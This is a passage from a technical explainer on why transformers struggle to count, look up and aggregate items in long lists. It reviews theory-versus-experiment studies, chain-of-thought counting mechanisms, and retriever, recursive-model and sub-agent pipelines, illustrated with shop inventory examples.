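Their experiments use small decoder-only models trained to check plans. One of the test domains, Colors, closely resembles a list of stock updates. Each entry adds a colour to a bag or removes one, and the model must judge whether the bags end up with the right contents. In one version, an entry can add a colour only if it is absent and remove it only if it is present. Counting is enough here, because a colour that started outside the bag is in it whenever additions outnumber removals. The other version allows redundant entries, such as adding red twice, so two additions and one removal could leave red in or out, depending on which came last.

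The models trained on plans of 11 to 100 entries. On plans of 101 to 200 entries, accuracy stayed high when every entry changed something and declined when entries could be redundant. The pattern was the same when the researchers varied the number of colours and the length of the plan separately.

The format of the records can determine whether a transformer can learn a task. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, so the final state depends on whether each light changed an even or odd number of times. Models scored no better than chance when the entries listed only the presses, but they generalised perfectly to longer plans when the entries also recorded the state of the lights before each press. By the same logic, a shop's log that records changes as "now in stock" or "now sold out", with no redundant entries, should be easier for a transformer than one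 that records them as "status changed".

### Seven theories and one set of tests

C-RASP is one of several conflicting theories about what transformers can do. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) worked out what seven of them predict for the same tasks.

| Theory | How it models a transformer | Any | Majority | Parity | Index | One-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
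| Star-free | each head picks exactly one token, no later than the current one | easy | hard | hard | hard | easy |
| AC⁰ | a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | easy | hard | hard | easy | easy |
| TC⁰ | the same circuit with gates that test whether a sum passes a threshold | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
| C-RASP | a program that counts | easy | easy | hard | hard | hard |
| MPC (massively parallel computation) | many machines exchanging messages for a few rounds | easy | easy | easy | easy | easy |
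| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | a short summary of the earlier text plus a few selected tokens | easy | hard | easy | easy | easy |
| Sensitivity | training fails if changing one item often changes the answer | easy | easy | hard | easy | – |

The first six theories concern whether a transformer that solves the task could exist, while Sensitivity concerns whether training could find one. The predictions are the same for one, two and three hops.

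To test length generalisation, Altabaa and colleagues trained models on lists of 8 to 32 items and tested them on lists of up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings and trained each combination five times. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100%. They counted a task as solved if at least one of the 135 trained models scored 90% or more at every tested length, which means about 95% correct on a balanced yes-or-no question. A developer who trains a single model may well fail on a task that they counted as solved.

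In a separate experiment, the researchers trained and tested one four-layer design on lists of the same length, with up to 65,536 examples. They also gave the tasks to five pretrained models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last column shows whether any of these five passed the 90% mark on 128-item lists.

| Task | Trained and tested at 256 | Trained up to 32, tested up to 256 | Pretrained, reasoning off, at 128 |
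|---|---|---|---|
| Any and All | solved | solved | solved |
| Majority | solved | solved | failed |
| Parity | failed | failed | failed |
| Index | solved | solved for the first 20 positions | failed |
| One-hop induction | solved | solved | failed |
| Two-hop induction | failed | failed | failed |
| Is this pair on the list? | failed | failed | solved |

The majority task is evidence against the three theories that predict it is hard. They assume that an attention head selects a few tokens, but a real head can average over the whole list.

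Models failed at Parity even on their training data. On lists of eight labels, with the largest training set, five models got only 49.7% to 59.1% of their training examples right. They had not even memorised the answers, although only 256 such lists exist and each appeared about 256 times in the training data. Altabaa and colleagues think Sensitivity comes closest to the cause. Changing any one label in Parity reverses the answer, so training gets little signal from partial solutions. When only two or three fixed positions mattered, models did learn whether the number of 1s in those positions was odd.

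Ordinary attention is far better suited to lookups than C-RASP implies. C-RASP counts evenly over everything so far and has no operation for looking something up by its content, yet one-hop induction generalised in 5 of the 27 combinations. The researchers also prove that a single ordinary attention head with vectors of 12 entries can look up one of 1,024 items by its key. For about a million items, the vectors need 22 entries, while the minimum size they prove for a C-RASP program is 512 times what it is for 1,024 items.

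Two hops were much harder. Models solved them only for lists of eight, even when training and test lists were the same length, and they never solved three hops. T5's near-perfect joins in *Neural Databases* show that not every chain of lookups is this hard, but T5 had the advantage of pre-training and distinctive names.

### When the training signal is the problem

The last row of the table covers a simple list question. The model gets a list of pairs and has to say whether a given pair is among them, as in "Did customer 12 buy product 40?" Small models failed to learn this when training marked only the final answer as right or wrong.

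Altabaa and colleagues then put the question before the list and trained the model to output, after each pair, whether that pair matched. With these changes, models solved the task at every length except 128, where the best run scored 87%. One combination generalised from 32 pairs to 256. The researchers attribute the improvement to the extra training signal. Moving the question may also have helped, as repeating it before the pairs did in *Lost in the Middle*, but under either explanation the architecture was already capable of answering the question.

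### Why the pretrained models gave different answers

Pretrained models found the pair without task-specific training. They solved Majority and Index on some short lists but failed on longer ones, even though small models learn Majority from scratch. At 128 items, they solved only tasks that depend on detecting a single item.

The failure on Index is surprising because the table lookups in Dai and Fan's tests were faultless. The results probably differ because the questions identify the item in different ways. A model can find "D" by matching the name, but to find "the item at position 70" it has to work out which item that is. Product lists with written item numbers should avoid this problem, since the model can match the number as it would a name.

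All five models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, and they had to answer without writing anything first. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the task settings at 128 items, so the failures show the limits of what a model can do in one pass.

### Why predictions of difficulty were more reliable

Across the 16 tasks with a comparable test of length generalisation, the seven theories predicted 34 times that a task would be hard and 68 times that it would be easy. They were right 27 times (79%) when they predicted a task would be hard and 33 times (49%) when they predicted it would be easy.

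Part of the gap arises because models failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so always predicting failure would have been right 62% of the time. Of the six theories that cover all 16 tasks, only C-RASP did better, with 13 correct.

The rest comes from how theorists decide that a task is easy. Some build a transformer by hand that solves the task, but training isn't guaranteed to find the same parameters. Showing that a task is in TC⁰ means only that the theory doesn't rule it out, and TC⁰ allows more computation than a real transformer can do. A proof that no transformer of a certain kind can solve a task avoids this weakness, because training can't find a solution that doesn't exist. Even so, a correct prediction can have the wrong explanation. Parity is correctly classed as hard because no C-RASP program solves it, but the models already failed on lists short enough to memorise.

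### Minimum, maximum and encoders

The comparison includes no task that asks for a smallest or largest value, so it provides little evidence about questions like "Which is the cheapest?" RASP-L can find a minimum or maximum in a single step, so the conjecture predicts that transformers should learn to answer this question at any length. But RASP-L's values are small whole numbers, so different values are always at least 1 apart. For the networks of Veličković and colleagues, the gaps between values narrowed on large sets, and RASP-L doesn't capture that difficulty.

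C-RASP leads to a similar answer. If prices are whole dollars from 1 to 20, the lowest price is $3 when the list contains a 3 but no 1 or 2. Finding the minimum then takes at most 20 Any questions, however long the list is. If the number of possible prices were unlimited, the program would have to keep growing. C\*-RASP doesn't solve this, because it can check whether two new identifiers match but not which of two new numbers is larger. A shop could make the question easier by rounding prices, but more items would tie.

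Finding the second-cheapest item is probably harder still, since Veličković and colleagues note that finding the second-smallest value may be difficult to learn even for lists of the trained length. *Positional Attention* (2024) trained ordinary transformers and a variant whose attention weights depend only on position to sort numbers and to find their minimum, median and sum. The two did about equally well on inputs like those in training, but the variant was steadier on unfamiliar inputs, including with 32 numbers.

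C-RASP and C\*-RASP describe decoder-only models, and no equivalent guarantee covers RoBERTa or T5's encoder. Experiments suggest that the task matters more than whether the model uses a causal mask. Altabaa and colleagues also trained models without a causal mask on tasks with a single answer at the end, and the results were similar to those with the mask, apart from some tasks that depend on a few fixed positions. The encoders that Ruoss and colleagues trained showed the same split between tasks, succeeding at sorting and failing at Parity.

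## Does writing out intermediate steps prevent the loss?

Writing out steps greatly reduces the loss on lists of moderate length but does not remove it. When twelve groups of models counted up to 20 records scattered through a text, writing a chain of thought first raised their average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Each step has to find only one record, which attention does well. But a longer list needs more steps, any step can miss an item, and a model that learned the steps on short lists often can't apply them to long ones.

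### Turning one count into many lookups

If a model answers "How many are vegan?" for the five yogurts immediately, it has one pass through a fixed number of layers, the same as it would have for five hundred. With a chain of thought, it can write "A vegan, 1; B organic, 1; C vegan, 2; D organic, 2; E vegan, 3" and then repeat the last number. For each entry, it has to find the next yogurt, look up its diet and add 1 or 0 to the number it has just written.

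Writing out intermediate steps avoids several obstacles from earlier sections. The model never has to distinguish an average of 20/50 from 21/50, because the running count is written in the text as a numeral. Computation grows with the list, because fifty entries take at least fifty passes through the layers. Parity also becomes manageable, because each step only has to switch between "even" and "odd" or leave the word as it is.

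Finding the cheapest yogurt also gets easier, because the model can write down the lowest price so far after each item and then compare only two prices at a time. Some comparisons stay difficult because the lowest prices in a long list are still close together.

Writing out intermediate steps has the drawback of lengthening the context. At eight tokens per entry, fifty yogurts take 400 tokens of reasoning and five hundred take 4,000. In a decoder-only model, every later step has to search those tokens along with the rest of the text.

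### Fine-tuning on the steps was not enough

In 2022, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned decoder-only models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity with strings of 10 to 21 digits, then tested them on strings of 3 to 40. Accuracy was near perfect at the trained lengths and fell quickly beyond them, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. In the experiment with 30-digit strings described earlier, accuracy was 100% on strings with 10 to 20 ones and no better than guessing on the rest. The researchers infer that the models had learned to count the ones all at once and match each count to an answer, which doesn't work for counts they hadn't seen in training.

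Fine-tuning the models to write out the running parity did not solve the problem. One possible cause was the models' use of T5's position encoding, since longer strings could involve distances not seen in training. The researchers added padding to keep the digit needed at each step at a familiar distance, but many errors remained. On strings longer than those in training, the models even made mistakes in the early steps, which they could perform on shorter strings. The extra digits seemed to draw attention away from the right one.

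Prompting without fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers reworded parity as a series of coin flips and put a few short solved examples in the prompt. Their largest model, with 128 billion parameters, could extend a three-flip example to a 20-flip problem, and its accuracy fell much less with length. Success depended on what the pretrained model could already do. It was weak on short programs that set true-or-false variables, and on these, fine-tuning with solved examples in the prompt was little better than fine-tuning without them.

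*Faith and Fate* reports a similar failure with GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. After fine-tuning on worked solutions to multiplication and other problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on worked multiplications for 40 epochs (passes through the data), which cost $40,000, did not help it multiply longer numbers.

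### Counting cities in an essay

Many current models can write long chains of thought, and users can switch this reasoning on or off. In September 2026, Shan and colleagues compared the two modes on the same questions. They inserted sentences such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86" into essays, using a different city for each sentence within a passage, and asked how many such sentences there were. The study covered 14 counts from 1 to 20 and eight text lengths from 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination.

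Without a chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply as the number of records rose, even in the shortest texts. At 1,000 tokens, median accuracy across the 12 groups was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and 0% with twenty. The table gives the average accuracy over all record counts and text lengths for six of the groups.

| Model | Immediate answer (%) | With chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
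| Qwen3-4B | 31.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.7 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 29.2 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.8 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 3-4B | 28.4 | 59.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 50.1 | 78.1 |

These are open-weight models with roughly 4 to 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 would miscount twenty cities.

Chain of thought did not stop the models from losing accuracy on longer texts. With chain of thought and five records, Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy fell from 100% at 1,000 tokens to 43.3% at 20,000. On texts of 25,000 to 100,000 tokens, the reported averages imply accuracy with reasoning of about 50% for Qwen3-32B and 78% for Gemma-4-31B, two larger models. Part of Qwen's loss may come from unfamiliar length, because most of these texts exceeded its original limit of 32,768 tokens and the main test did not use the YaRN extension.

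Reasoning first can even lower accuracy on an easy question. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-32B was right 22 times out of 30 when it answered immediately and 14 times when it reasoned first. Twelve of the 16 failures hit the output limit of 4,096 tokens, and in nine of those the model was repeating phrases. DeepSeek-R1 similarly left answers unfinished on *Oolong*.

### Broad retrieval: one look at all the records

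To find out how the models count, Shan and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B on texts of about 10,000 tokens. When a model answers immediately, some attention heads at the last token before the answer spread their attention over many records at once. The researchers call this broad retrieval and score each head by

$$B=\frac{M\,e^{H}}{N},\qquad H=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\ln p_j$$

Here N is the number of records, M is the share of the head's attention that goes to them, and $p_j$ is the fraction of M on record j. The term $e^{H}$ is an effective number of records. If a head puts 0.6 of its attention on ten records, the score is 0.6 when that attention is divided equally ($e^{H}$ = 10) and 0.06 when it all goes to one record ($e^{H}$ = 1). The highest-scoring heads in both models effectively covered about 80% of the records.

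The information these heads collect is imprecise. The vector at the end of each record carries a rough count of the records so far. The average vectors for "first", "second" and so on lie along an orderly curve, but individual vectors for different counts overlap. A simple classifier that assigned each vector to the nearest average got the running count right 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, against 10% for guessing. At the answer token, the noise relative to the distance between neighbouring counts was about eight times larger for counts of 8 to 10 than for counts of 1 to 3, mainly because the averages were closer together. The same crowding appears when attention averages over long lists, although the study does not show that averaging causes it here.

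Three interventions tested whether the models use this pathway. In one, the researchers replaced the records with ordinary text and then restored the records' original vectors at one layer at a time. Restoring them at the first layer reduced the counting error, measured as a percentage of the true count, by 47 to 50 percentage points. Restoring them after layer 23 of 36 in Qwen or layer 18 of 42 in Gemma reduced it by less than 5 points, so by then the useful information had left the records' positions.

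The researchers next switched off the broad-retrieval heads at the answer token. This changed Qwen's answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, while switching off random heads in the same layers changed it by 4.0%. In Gemma, the figures were 24.7% and 6.0%. Finally, they copied the last layer's answer-token vector from one prompt to another with a different count. Qwen then gave the first prompt's count in 23 of 24 cases, and Gemma did so in all 26.

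### Targeted retrieval: one record at a time

With a chain of thought, the same models list the records one by one, and certain heads attend mainly to the next record (targeted retrieval). In one passage, about 90% of one Qwen head's attention to records went to the next record.

In ten test cases per model, switching off the selected heads raised the failure rate for listing the next record by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads. Every final count was also wrong with the selected heads off. The evidence about final counts is weaker, because switching off random heads also raised the final-count failure rate, by 36.7 points in Qwen and 56.7 in Gemma.

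A further experiment changed the model's place in the list. The researchers used lists without numbers, so the model couldn't read its position from the text. They then copied the vectors of, for example, the sixth listed record onto the fifth. Qwen skipped the sixth record and wrote the seventh next in 24 of 30 trials, and Gemma did so in 21 of 30. Both then nearly always continued in order. Copying a record's own vectors back onto it almost never caused a skip. The copied vectors contain the city's name as well as any count, so the models may have used the name to find the next record, rather than a separate counter.

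When the model gives its total, it relies on the list it wrote. Blanking out the original records after the list was complete left accuracy at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while blanking out the list instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%.

Shan and colleagues also report that the internal counts are much sharper with reasoning, with a classifier accuracy of 98% against 46% without it. That comparison used only Qwen's correct, neatly numbered lists. Over all of Qwen's lists, the accuracy with reasoning was 58.9%, a much smaller improvement.

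Writing out intermediate steps can help even without a dedicated reasoning mode. With reasoning switched off, the researchers told Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to list every record as an unnumbered bullet point before giving the total. Qwen3-8B got both the list and the total right for 297 of 300 texts, and Gemma-4-E4B did so for 229. In another experiment, they trained two small transformers from scratch to count characters in scrambled Shakespeare. The one that learned to list the characters first reached 95% accuracy, compared with 21% for the one that answered directly.

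### How small misses add up

Suppose a model misses 1% of the items as it goes through a list, and any miss makes the count wrong. If the misses are independent, accuracy follows the p^n formula from the section on RoBERTa and T5, with p = 0.99. The table also shows two cases that don't follow this formula.

| Items | Count right, independent misses (%) | Count right, all misses in half the lists (%) | Cheapest item not missed (%) |
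|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| 20 | 82 | 83 | 99 |
| 100 | 37 | 57 | 99 |

To count 100 items correctly 95% of the time, the model could miss only about one item in 2,000. It could miss items more often and still identify the cheapest yogurt, because only missing that yogurt would make the answer wrong.

The middle column drops the independence assumption. The average miss rate is still 1%, but half the lists have a rate of 2% and the other half have none, as might happen if one supplier's product descriptions were harder to read. The two cases have almost the same accuracy at five items but differ by 20 points at 100. A model can also make an error and still reach the right answer, either because it skips one item and counts another twice or because it checks its list and finds the omission.

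Shan and colleagues fitted the formula to their results with a separate miss rate for each text length. It predicted the median accuracy at a count left out of the fit to within about 3.6 points. But they fitted only final answers, and they caution that a good fit does not show that the steps fail independently. Anil and colleagues had looked at the steps themselves. The error rate per step stayed roughly constant in the 128-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning with solved examples in the prompt. In models fine-tuned to write steps without such examples, it jumped once the input was longer than in training, so a miss rate measured on short lists would not predict the failure on longer ones.

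The miss rate also rises with the length of the surrounding text. In 11 of the 12 groups that Shan and colleagues tested, a straight line fit this rise better than a logarithmic curve did. But when they fitted the line to texts of up to 20,000 tokens, its predictions for Qwen3-32B on longer texts were typically wrong by 44 points. Tests on short texts are therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle a catalogue five times as long.

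### Named cities and identical letters

These gains seem to conflict with Dai and Fan's finding that reasoning left the median model's capacity for counting identical letters unchanged. But targeted retrieval fits their explanation that a model loses its place among identical items. After writing "Seoul, 86", a model can find that sentence again and move on to the next record, but it can't use a written "a" to find its place because all the letters are the same.

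The two tests also cover different ranges. Dai and Fan's median model could already count 50 identical letters in a row, so reasoning could improve little at counts below 20. Shan and colleagues' models failed at ten records without reasoning because they had to find the records among thousands of other words. Nobody appears to have tested the same models on scattered records that are all identical, or on hundreds of scattered records with different names. Models should handle a list of yogurts like the cities as long as each product has a distinct name or number. A catalogue with forty rows that all read "vanilla yogurt, 3.10" is closer to the row of letters.

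### Why a longer text weakens each step

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind C-RASP) explain mathematically how steps learned on short problems can carry over to long ones in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*. In their task, each statement links two variables, as in "b is a changed by this rule", and the model writes the value of each variable in turn. At each step, the model does two lookups, one for the next rule and one for the value it just wrote, and then applies the rule once.

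A one-layer decoder-only transformer can provably learn this by ordinary gradient descent on problems of one and two steps. For a simple family of rules, the trained model solves problems of up to about $d^{c}$ steps, where d is the vocabulary size and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c were 0.5, a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols would allow roughly 100 steps.

Applying the rule is equally hard at every length, because that part of the network works only on what attention delivers. Attention is the part that weakens. Let ε be the share of attention that goes to irrelevant statements in two-step problems. Ignoring constants, the share in a problem of L steps is at most about

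$$\frac{L}{L+1/\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.001, this is 1% for 10 steps, 9% for 100 and 50% for 1,000. With ε = 0.05, it is 33% for 10 steps. The dilution described in the section on attention acts here on every step of the chain. It gives a reason for Shan and colleagues' finding that a longer text raises the miss rate even when the number of records stays the same.

The structure of the task determines how small ε gets. In a harder family of rules, many different rules turn the same old value into the same new one, so the model can attend partly to the wrong statement and still write the right value. Training then stops improving attention too early, and the theorem guarantees only a constant-factor extension, such as doubling the length. Something similar could happen with yogurts if nearly every product in the training lists is vegan, because a model that reads the wrong row will usually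 still get the right label, and training will do little to correct which row it reads.

Huang and colleagues trained small models on five-step problems. Models trained on simple rules stayed nearly perfect up to 160 steps, but those trained on harder rules failed soon past five. The researchers then had a harder-rules model solve ten-step problems, trained it on its own solutions, and repeated this at 20 and 40 steps. After that, it matched the simple-rules models up to 160 steps. This is an easy way to lengthen the training lists, provided that the model's answers at the next length are still mostly right.

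The proof requires strong simplifications. The model has no positional encoding, most of its attention matrix stays at zero, and no variable appears in two places in the chain. This last condition gives every lookup a unique name to match, as with the cities.

### When answering directly works better

Writing out intermediate steps doesn't always work better than answering directly on longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. One version wrote out a proof first, and the other answered immediately. Both were trained on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested on statements with longer proofs.

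The researchers describe a task by its depth, the number of steps a solution takes, and its breadth, the number of different problems of a given size. Writing proofs helped on broad, shallow sets of statements. On narrow, deep sets, direct answers did better than written proofs, by as much as 50 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model. One of these narrow sets amounts to asking whether a given statement appears in a list, much like "Is there a mango yogurt?"

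The models that wrote proofs made fewer wrong judgements overall, but on deep problems they often never reached an answer. To see whether this pattern was specific to logic, Tong and colleagues also studied a one-layer transformer that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. Doubling the model's width doubled the depth it could handle when it answered directly, but increased that depth by only about 40% when it wrote out the chain, because a longer chain diluted the relevant signal.

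For a shop assistant, this suggests writing out intermediate steps for requests that combine conditions in many ways and answering plain membership questions directly. The evidence is indirect, however, because all the models learned from fixed, machine-made proofs. The researchers note that models trained by reinforcement learning to produce their own reasoning may behave differently.

### Writing a summary and starting again

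If long reasoning weakens each step, one remedy is to discard most of it. In a summarised chain of thought, the model writes a stretch of reasoning, condenses it into a summary, and continues from the summary alone. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves that a transformer can carry out any computation this way with a context proportional to the memory the computation needs. With an ordinary chain of thought, the context grows with the number of steps. The model's depth and width also have to grow, but only with the logarithm of the memory in the summarised case and of the number of steps in the ordinary case.

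One set of experiments trained small decoder-only models to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku. Six layers were enough when the models summarised their progress every 512 tokens. Without summaries, a six-layer model trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens failed well before that length. Increasing the depth to eight layers fixed this, but higher numerical precision did not. A 12-layer model that wrote summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, whose solutions take between one and nine million tokens without summaries. It had trained only on puzzles whose solutions take up to 4,096 tokens without summaries.

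A Sudoku summary never grows because the grid always has 81 cells, but the summary of a product list has to include every item the model has not yet read, since the model continues from the summary alone. After 250 of 500 yogurts, the summary could hold "120 vegan so far" and the remaining 250 rows. The model no longer needs the first half of the list, but it has to copy the second half without dropping a row, and Dai and Fan found that copying is unreliable for long runs of identical items. Summaries therefore help most when the reasoning is long and the list is short.

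### What carries over to T5

RoBERTa can't write out intermediate steps on its own because it outputs labels, not text. T5 has a decoder that can write them, but the experiments and proofs in this section all concern decoder-only models, so applying their results to T5 depends on comparing the designs.

T5 should have an advantage over decoder-only models because its decoder reads the list through cross-attention, which doesn't include the written steps. Longer reasoning would therefore not dilute that attention, although a longer list would. In a decoder-only model, the list and the written steps share one softmax, so each new step takes a little attention from the list.

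T5's size and training are disadvantages. Prompting succeeded in 2022 with a pretrained model of 128 billion parameters, about two thousand times as many as the T5-small that Beygi and colleagues used. A developer would have to teach T5-small the steps by fine-tuning, the method that failed to extend to longer inputs. T5's position encoding doesn't solve this problem, since the models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned used the same one.

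Writing out every item also requires long answers, and T5 left items out of long answers in the yogurt experiments. A team that wants T5 to count the vegan yogurts in lists of up to fifty this way should include fifty-item lists, with every step written out, in the training data. It should score the steps as well as the final number, because leaving out a yogurt changes the total only if that yogurt is vegan.

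## Does it help to split the list or let a program do the aggregation?

Splitting the list or letting a program do the aggregation usually helps. A model makes fewer mistakes on each item when it reads only a few at a time, and a program can add up any number of partial results without error. On one set of questions about long inputs, GPT-5 scored 59% when it read the whole input and 81% when it wrote a script that divided the work among many copies of itself. But the system still has to find the right items and judge each one correctly. In one of the earliest designs, errors in finding the items cancelled almost the whole gain.

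### A retriever, a T5 and ordinary code

After T5 lost almost 20 points to distractors on lists of 25 facts, Thorne and colleagues built a system in which T5 reads only one or two facts at a time. It works in three steps:

1. A retriever collects small groups of facts, each sufficient for one part of the answer.
2. A fine-tuned T5 reads the question with one group at a time and writes a partial answer in a fixed format.
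3. Ordinary code counts, compares or lists the partial answers.

One could ask "Who is the oldest person?" about four facts from their example database: Teuvo was born in 1912, Sheryl's mother gave birth to her in 1978, Sarah was born in 1982, and Nicholas is a doctor.

The retriever uses two fine-tuned BERT encoders. One turns every fact into a vector in advance, and the other turns the question into a vector. The retriever scores each fact by the dot product of its vector with the question's vector, and scores a "stop" vector the same way. Each fact that scores above a threshold starts its own group, so the facts about Teuvo, Sheryl and Sarah should each start one. For each group, the retriever then encodes the question together with the group's fact and scores everything again. Each group needs only one birth year here, so "stop" should score highest and close the group. For "Whose spouse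 is a doctor?", the group that starts with "Sheryl is Nicholas's wife" should gain "Nicholas is a doctor" in the second round.

T5 then reads the three groups separately and writes an operation, a name and a number for each, something like "smallest, Teuvo, 1912". If the retriever also passes on the fact about Nicholas's job, T5 should write that this fact contributes nothing. Thorne and colleagues trained T5 to do this by pairing questions with random facts and by adding irrelevant facts to some of the correct groups.

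Finally, the code takes the operation that appears in most of the partial answers, compares 1912, 1978 and 1982, and returns Teuvo, so T5 never compares two years. In 1.4% of cases, the system chose the wrong operation or T5 produced output that the code could not read.

### Retrieval errors on 25 facts

The system scored 90.1% on the 25-fact databases when it was given the right groups, compared with 85.6% for a T5 that received the relevant facts all at once. When the retriever had to find the groups itself, the score fell to about 67%, only a point above the 66% that T5 scored by reading the whole database with no retriever.

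| Question type | T5 alone, relevant facts supplied (%) | System, right groups supplied (%) | System with its own retriever (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum or maximum | 78.2 | 89.7 | 74.0 |
| Count | 87.3 | 94.7 | 50.8 |
| Yes or no | 99.3 | 99.1 | 77.8 |
| Set of answers | 89.2 | 85.3 | 65.3 |

With retrieval errors removed, the code helped on questions that need a calculation. It didn't help on set questions, where T5 alone scored four points higher. Set questions require no calculation, so the code can't make up for mistakes in the separate readings.

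The retriever hurt accuracy most on count questions. It found 83% of the relevant groups, and only 60% of the groups it returned were relevant. If it misses each group independently, it finds every group 57% of the time when the count is three and 16% of the time when the count is ten. For minimum and maximum questions it found 93% of the groups, and when the question asks for the oldest person, missing someone changes the answer only if that person is the oldest.

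Thorne and colleagues trained T5 on databases of 25 facts and then applied the system to databases of up to 1,000. When it received the right groups of facts, it stayed accurate on most question types, since each group still has one or two facts however long the list is. With the real retriever, errors increased with the size of the database, although they state in their abstract that the system keeps its accuracy on larger databases. On yes-or-no questions, a plain word search followed by T5 scored 89%, more than the full system, because those questions share words with the facts they depend on.

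### Models that call themselves on parts of the list

Newer systems can avoid the retriever by going through the whole list in pieces. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) keep the list out of the main model's context. Their software stores it as a variable in a Python session and gives the model a short description of it, such as its length and first few characters. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a language model with an instruction, and stores the replies. For 500 yogurts, it could cut the list into ten pieces of fifty, have a smaller model label each product as vegan or not, and count the vegan labels in Python.

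In the main tests, GPT-5 wrote the code and GPT-5 mini handled the pieces. One test used 50 *Oolong* questions over 131,000 tokens. The other used F1 to score 20 questions whose answers depend on comparing pairs of entries, over 32,000 tokens.

| Method | *Oolong* (%) | Pair questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the input directly | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 writes code but cannot call a model | 36.0 | 43.9 |
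| The code can call a model | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The called models can make calls too, up to three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Code without model calls did worse than direct reading on *Oolong*, which requires judging what each text is about. In some of the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, a model without these calls fell back on searching for keywords. Code with model calls beat direct reading by 12 points on *Oolong*, or about six questions out of 50, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The gain on pair questions is far too large to be chance.

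The method consistently beat direct reading only above about 16,000 tokens. At 60 tokens per yogurt, that is more than 250 yogurts, so splitting a list of fifty this way probably wouldn't help.

Models that are worse at programming do worse with this method. Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter open-weight model, went from 36% to 48% on *Oolong* with one level of model calls but fell to 26% with two, because it often made syntax errors and the models it called repeated them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), a small replication with 20 *Oolong* questions of up to about 65,000 tokens, found a larger loss for Kimi K2, which scored 86.6% when it read the input directly, 60.0% with one level of calls and 55.0% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from zero to 42.1%, but it scored zero mostly because it gave long explanations where the scoring program expected a short answer.

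Wang also tried the method on lookups, which both models had answered perfectly without help. With two levels of calls, DeepSeek's accuracy fell to 70% and its average time per question rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. In one case, DeepSeek was asked to find the "magic numbers" in a text and returned the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

### Agents that write a script for every entry

A coding agent is a model that can open files and run programs. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary coding agents on long inputs stored as files. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the main agent writes a script that launches many sub-agents in parallel. Each sub-agent has its own context and tools, and judges one entry or a group of entries. The sub-agents write their results to a shared file, and the script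 combines them.

They ran it on 199 *Oolong* questions over inputs of 1,000 to 4 million tokens and compared its scores with those Cao and colleagues reported for three other methods. Every row uses GPT-5.

| Method | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Read the whole input | 59.2 |
| Recursive language model | 64.4 |
| Coding agent | 71.8 |
| Script that launches sub-agents | 81.4 |

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the last method scored 89.8%. The comparison is a little unfair to direct reading, because inputs at four of the 13 lengths exceed GPT-5's limit of 272,000 input tokens. Lumer and colleagues attribute the coding agent's lower score to its relying on text patterns instead of judgement, for example counting a message as spam because it contains a certain word.

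Accuracy still falls with length. The GPT-5 version scored 92.3% at 64,000 tokens, 73.3% at 131,000 and 66.7% at 4 million, though there were only 14 to 16 questions at each length. It scored 69.3% on numerical answers and at least 86% on answers that name a category or a user. Since a program adds correctly, most of the remaining miscounts probably come from texts that the sub-agents misjudged, skipped or counted twice.

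Accuracy also depends a lot on how finely the model divides the work. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports that recursive language models sometimes gave a whole counting job to a single sub-model, which then counted unreliably. The paper's agent, DOLORES, learns from a few handwritten examples to break a task into much smaller steps. With Llama 3.3 70B, DOLORES scored 15.1% on *Oolong*'s difficult transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, compared with 7.9% for the best of the other methods. It used 12.9 times as many tokens on average across four benchmarks. Without the handwritten examples, its score on the transcripts with Qwen3-32B fell from 13.2% to 3.6%.

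*LCM* (2026) takes the decision away from the model. The model names a file, writes one instruction and specifies the output format, and the software applies the instruction to every entry. Thorne and colleagues did something similar with T5, but a general-purpose model can follow a new instruction without fine-tuning.

### A tally kept beside a frozen model

Some partial totals are hard to combine even when each one is correct. Suppose a shop wants to know how many different customers bought vegan yogurt, and ten workers each count those customers in a tenth of the orders. If a customer's yogurt orders are split between two workers, adding the ten totals will count her twice.

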